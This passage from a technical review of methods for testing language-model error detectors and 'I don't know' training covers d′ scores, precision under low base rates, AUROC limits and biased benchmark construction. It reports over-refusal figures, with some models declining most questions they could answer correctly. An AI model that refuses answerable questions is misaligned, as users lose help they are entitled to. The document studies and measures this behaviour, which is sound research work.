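*d′* = z(share of right answers with a "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with a "yes")

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means the "yes" carries no information, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect. The other columns, calculated from their published rates, show how often the model answered "no" for questions it got right (which would be over-refusal) and for questions it got wrong.

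| Model | *d′* before | *d′* after | "No" when right, before | "No" when right, after | "No" when wrong, before | "No" when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42% | 42% | 50% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 77% | 29% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 52% | 19% | 76% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 80% | 31% | 81% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 83% | 27% | 88% | 61% |

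Before training, most of these models answered "no" to nearly every question. Afterwards, four of the five did so much less often on questions they could answer, but they also missed more of their errors. The improvement is modest, since the trained Qwen2.5-7B would still decline about a fifth of the questions it can answer and catch only half of its errors.

Larger commercial models had similar scores without this training (0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Claude got 93% of the questions right, including 82% of those it said it didn't know the answer to. When a model makes so few errors, even a fairly good self-report flags mostly correct answers.

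Park and colleagues also tested a prompt that was not part of the training, which told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-3B behaved appropriately on 78% of questions, up from 60%, either answering correctly or declining a question it would have got wrong. Its accuracy fell from 51% to 41%, so the option to decline reduced its correct answers by about a fifth.

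Another test used invented events to check that the model wasn't just recognising familiar names. Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned half of the facts in a fictional dataset and then went through ESMA training on TriviaQA. Its *d′* on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that it was drawing on its own knowledge. But the share of replies that matched its actual performance fell from 54% to 49%, about what it would have scored by always answering "no", so the result only weakly supports their conclusion.

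### Which questions a model ought to decline

All of these methods use the model's errors on a test to define when a refusal is appropriate. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, object that such tests of honesty ignore the model's pretraining data. An "I don't know" is honest if the fact was never in that data, but is more likely to be over-refusal if the fact appeared there thousands of times. A correct answer to a question that the data did not cover could be a lucky guess.

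Their benchmark uses Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data are public, so researchers can check whether the model had a chance to learn each fact. Kusuma and colleagues also use the pretraining data to make the model more honest.

*NanoKnow* (2026) tested eight versions of nanochat, a small open model, and found that closed-book accuracy depended strongly on how often the answer occurred in the pretraining data. A refusal can therefore be honest even when the fact is somewhere in the data. A sensible test would group questions by how often their answers occur in the data and compare refusal rates across the groups, instead of dividing the questions into "seen" and "unseen".

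Outsiders can approximate both groups of questions even for commercial models whose pretraining data is private. The model should decline questions about invented things or about events after its training data ends. It should answer questions that it repeatedly answers correctly under other prompts, and any refusals on those questions directly measure over-refusal.

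## Measuring how far a flag can be trusted

Many tests of detectors use equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, a good model is right most of the time. The detector then has far more right answers to flag by mistake, so a smaller share of its flags are correct than in the test.

### Why precision falls when errors are rare

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of right answers that the detector flags. Flagged wrong answers make up *br* of all answers, and flagged right answers make up (1 − *b*)*f*, so

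precision = *br* / [*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The table applies this to 1,000 answers and a detector that flags 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones.

| Base rate | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 25 | 89% |
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 2% | 8 | 49 | 14% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its precision depends on how often the model errs. If its precision is 89% on a balanced error dataset, more than half of its flags will be false alarms in ordinary use on a model that gets one in ten answers wrong.

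The same formula can give the odds that a flag is correct:

precision / (1 − precision) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*r* / *f*]

For this detector *r*/*f* is 8, so the odds that a flagged answer is wrong are 8 to 1 when half of all answers are wrong and 8 to 9 when a tenth are. To reach 90% precision in the second case with the same recall, it could flag at most about 0.5% of right answers, a tenth of its present rate.

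This version makes published figures easy to convert. The 83.8% precision of GPT-3.5 Turbo's step-by-step check in Kadotani and colleagues' balanced test would fall to about 36% at a base rate of 10%. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 93.1% accuracy on HaluEval, a widely used test collection, and notes that HaluEval is balanced while real-world data are not. If that detector errs equally often on right and wrong answers, its precision at the same 10% base rate would be 60%.

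These conversions assume that *r* and *f* stay the same when the questions change, which is only roughly true. For example, right answers to hard questions probably cause more false alarms than right answers to easy ones. A converted figure is good enough to rule out a weak detector, but a reliable figure has to be measured on ordinary questions.

### How many flags a test needs

Suppose a researcher checks 50 flags and finds 47 correct, a precision of 94%. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a range of 87% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

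[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of flags, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 84% to 98%, so as many as one flag in six could be a false alarm. With 470 correct flags out of 500, the interval narrows to between 92% and 96%.

At a base rate of 10%, the detector in the table flags 85 of every 1,000 answers, so collecting 50 flags takes about 590 answers and collecting 500 takes about 5,900. The uncertainty in recall depends instead on the number of wrong answers. If the detector catches 40 of 100 wrong answers, its true recall could be from 31% to 50%.

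All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A detector that handles one of them well will probably handle most of them well, so they provide much less evidence than 119 unrelated questions. Researchers can remove near-duplicates or calculate the interval by resampling whole topics instead of single questions.

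Choosing the threshold on the same answers used for the final score, rather than on a separate set, also inflates the result, because the best of many thresholds does well partly by chance.

### What AUROC leaves out

Since precision changes with the base rate, many researchers prefer AUROC, which doesn't. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of errors that models make when they call other software, recommends AUROC for comparing models with different error rates. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 detectors, uses it as the main measure.

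Unlike AUROC, PR-AUC rises with the base rate even for random flags. When *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored random predictions on different mixtures of cases, the average AUROC stayed at about 0.5, although a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance.

But AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Imagine two detectors tested on 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong:

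- Detector A gives 40 of the wrong answers higher scores than any right answer. It scores everything else at random.
- Detector B gives 360 of the 900 right answers lower scores than any wrong answer. It scores everything else at random.

A and B both have an AUROC of 0.70. A can flag 40 errors with no false alarms. B can only narrow the search to 640 answers, of which 100 are wrong, so its precision is about 16% at any threshold within that group. Only A would be useful for warning users.

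Real detectors can have the same problem. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors to find the first token of each false passage written by SmolLM2, a small open model. Their simplest detector had an AUROC of 0.90, but it found only 39% of these tokens, and only 32% of its flags were correct. Most of its flags were wrong, despite a false-alarm rate of just 2%, because other tokens outnumbered the target tokens by forty to one.

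Obeso and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on TriviaQA, but it flagged 10% of the correct details in their test. At that rate, if 10% of all details were wrong, about half of its flags would be false alarms. A stricter threshold would improve precision, but the AUROC doesn't show how much recall would drop.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports results for probes that predict whether a model will fail on a corrupted prompt. The probes had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80. When they flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, they caught 16% to 33% of the failures, with a precision of 58% to 77%. That precision depended partly on failures being common, since the figures imply that at least 17% of all the prompts led to failures.

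A more informative measure is recall at a fixed precision. The researcher decides how often a flag must be correct, for example 90% of the time, and reports the largest share of errors the detector can catch while meeting that standard. In the example above, detector A catches about 40% of errors and detector B catches none. The researcher should also report the base rate of errors, because a detector that meets the standard on a balanced dataset may not meet it in ordinary use.

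### Choosing questions because a model failed them

Suppose an old model and a new one each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 60 of those questions are the same. A researcher then compares the models on only the 100 questions that the old one got wrong. The old model scores 0% and the new one 40%, even though they are equally accurate on the full set. A dataset built from one model's errors therefore can't show whether that model's successor is better. Even the old model would probably score above 0% if it were asked the same questions again, since some of its answers vary.

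Milder versions of this effect occur in public benchmarks. For SimpleQA, released in 2024, OpenAI's trainers wrote questions and looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. They kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong, according to Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. If each answer has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of wrong answers on the questions that remain is

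*e* / [1 − (1 − *e*)⁴]

This raises a 10% error rate to 29%, but a 50% error rate only to 53%. The increase is larger if the four models tend to fail on the same questions.

Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't used to select the questions, got 28.9% right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions were clearly hard for other models too. Claude declined 35% of the questions, though, and was right more often than GPT-4o on those it answered (44.5% against 38.0%). Without an unfiltered set of questions to compare with, we can't tell how much the selection lowered GPT-4o's score. SimpleQA error rates, such as o4-mini's 76.8%, therefore don't show how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions.

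Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured how much a model's score falls when it helps choose the questions. Using stored results from MMLU and BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, he simulated panels of models that vote on which questions to keep. A model's vote matters only when the rest of the panel is evenly balanced. The question then stays if the model fails it and goes if the model solves it, so the model's vote can lower its score on the remaining questions but never raise it.

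The loss averaged 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU with eight models on the panel. It was 0.39 on BigCodeBench with 96 models and 1.03 on MMLU with 64. About a third of the BigCodeBench loss remained when Li scored the models on their answers to reworded tasks, which hadn't counted in the vote. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, models in that family that hadn't voted also lost 0.66 points relative to similar models from outside it.

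These effects can change a ranking. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU whose creators removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Four of the eight were from the Llama 2 family. Li compared systems on the remaining MMLU questions and found 36 pairs whose order clearly reversed. In every pair, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. He found no clear reversals among systems unrelated to the panel. Li describes the panel studies as exploratory, and neither benchmark consists of short factual questions, so the effect could be larger or smaller for knowledge errors. A dataset built from a single model's failures is still the most extreme case, because its panel contains only that model.

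Selecting questions that a model gets wrong also tends to select questions whose labels are disputed. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language tests with 18 models and found that the remaining examples were disproportionately ones on which human annotators had disagreed. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering.

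### How newer benchmarks choose questions

One remedy is to use several companies' models to select the questions. Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, correcting answers and balancing topics. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrong. GPT-4o's score was 3.5 points lower on the reduced set than on the original, Claude Opus 4's was 4.0 lower and Claude Sonnet 4's was 4.4 lower, while o4-mini's was 2.9 higher.

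This roughly fits Li's results, since GPT-4o was a voter and the two Claude models are successors of another voter. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because none of the Gemini models changed significantly and the corrections altered the questions in other ways. *AA-Omniscience* also uses results from many companies' models to keep its questions difficult. This should make each model's penalty smaller, but any voter that also appears in the ranking is still penalized.

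The FACTS Parametric benchmark, which Google released in December 2025, uses one group of models to filter its questions and ranks another. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, began with questions that had interested many users. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, drafted answers, and the researchers kept the questions whose answers Wikipedia supported. Five open-weight models then answered without search, and the researchers kept only the questions that all five failed. Three people checked each remaining question. The main ranking covers commercial models, none of which was among those five.

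This removes the penalty for a model's own vote, but the scores still don't measure accuracy on ordinary questions. Cheng and colleagues chose the least frequent of the eligible topics, and a question that five strong models all fail is not typical of what people ask. Gemini 2.5 Pro also affected the selection, because a question was included only if Gemini had found a supported answer. Google's models take the first two places, with 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the answers, but adding graders from OpenAI and xAI left the ranking the same, so biased grading is unlikely to explain the lead.

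### Detectors that only recognise hard questions

Recognising obscure subjects is only one of the shortcuts a detector can learn. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several others:

- Some topics have higher error rates. If a model is weak in history, a detector can flag every history question, including the ones the model can answer.
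- Some types of question are easier to guess. On the question set Mintaka, Llama-3-8B got 73% of yes/no questions right but only 40% of those asking for a number.
- Some questions have several right answers but only one reference answer. One set lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" counts as wrong. A detector can learn to flag all questions about people's fields of work.

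To measure how much these shortcuts contribute, Seo and colleagues trained a second detector that had no access to the target model. It used sBERT, a network with 22.7 million parameters that turns a question into an embedding. sBERT is good enough to recognise topics and question types but too small to hold many facts. A classifier then learned to predict from the embedding whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Seo and colleagues subtract this detector's score from the probe's, and treat the difference as the contribution of the model's own knowledge:

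contribution of the model's knowledge ≈ probe's AUROC − question-only AUROC

They also repeated the test with different topics in the training and test sets. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| Question set | Question only, shared topics | Probe, shared topics | Question only, new topics | Probe, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
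| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

ParaRel and Mintaka questions have short answers, while Explain questions call for longer explanations. For Mintaka, the last two columns also leave out yes/no and numerical questions.

On ParaRel, a detector that saw only the question did nearly as well as the probe, and both did much worse on new topics. The probe still did better than the question-only detector in every comparison, so it wasn't relying on shortcuts alone. Once the shortcuts were removed, the probe's advantage rose from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain. Seo and colleagues' claim that the advantage grows without shortcuts therefore doesn't hold for Explain.

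The subtraction is only a rough guide, partly because the two sources of information can overlap. If a model knows little about chemistry, a probe might detect the model's uncertainty while the question-only detector gets the same result from the topic. The subtraction then removes a real signal from the probe's score. The probe may also pick up clues in the wording that sBERT misses, which makes the difference too large. The question-only detector has learned which kinds of question this particular model fails, so its shortcuts are still useful as long as users keep asking similar questions.

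On new topics, a simpler detector scored slightly higher than the probe on both ParaRel (0.73) and Mintaka (0.76). Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens.

Other studies also suggest that much of what probes detect is difficulty common to many models. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the average failure rate of five other models on an item predicted a model's failure with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, while a probe on the model itself reached only 0.58 to 0.72. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to judge their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions, and Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers.

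*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) separates what a particular model knows from how hard a question is. On ordinary test sets, a probe on a model's own activations predicted its errors no better than a probe on another model's. Models agree on most questions, so either probe can succeed by recognising the hard ones, which hides any advantage of using the model's own activations. On only the questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations were consistently better for factual questions, though not for maths. This is the best evidence here that probes can detect what a particular model knows.

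A detector can also score well on invented wrong answers by relying on their wording. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared the words in HaluEval's false answers with those in its reference answers and reached an AUROC of 0.98 without a language model. A similar score from a detector on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise real errors.

### A test protocol

The following protocol is for a detector built for one model. The numbers are for a hypothetical case in which the model gets 10% of its users' questions wrong and the detector has the same recall (40%) and false-alarm rate (5%) as before.

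1. **Split by topic.** Divide the error dataset into one part for training the detector, one for choosing the threshold and one for testing, with no topic in more than one part. Remove near-duplicates first.

2. **Include questions from real users.** Take a random sample, without dropping the questions that the model gets right. Out of 10,000 answers, the detector would flag about 850. Labelling all of those gives its precision to within about three percentage points. Labelling 1,000 of the other 9,150, chosen at random, would turn up about 66 missed errors, enough to place recall between roughly 35% and 47%. This takes 1,850 labels instead of 10,000.

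3. **Compare with a detector that sees only the question.** *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a cheap recipe, which is to count the words and word pairs in each question, give rare ones more weight, and fit a logistic regression to the same labels. It credits a probe only with its improvement over the strongest such baseline. If a second model's answers are available, compare the detectors again on the questions that only one of the two models got right.

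4. **Audit labels by hand.** For SimpleQA, a third trainer answered 1,000 finished questions and disagreed with the reference answer on 5.6%. After reading all of these cases, Wei and colleagues put about half down to faults in the data. The people doing the audit should not know which answers the detector flagged, and they should not check only its apparent mistakes. Otherwise every correction would count in the detector's favour, and labels that wrongly agree with it would stay. The audit should cover the grader too, since a few grading mistakes can produce many false errors.

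5. **Repeat after each model update.** On FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 got 55.8% of questions right and the later GPT-5.1 only 43.2%, while the share of wrong answers rose from about 31% to more than 45%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would rise from 78% to 87% even though the model had become less accurate. They probably wouldn't stay the same, particularly for a probe, because its weights fit the old model's activations.
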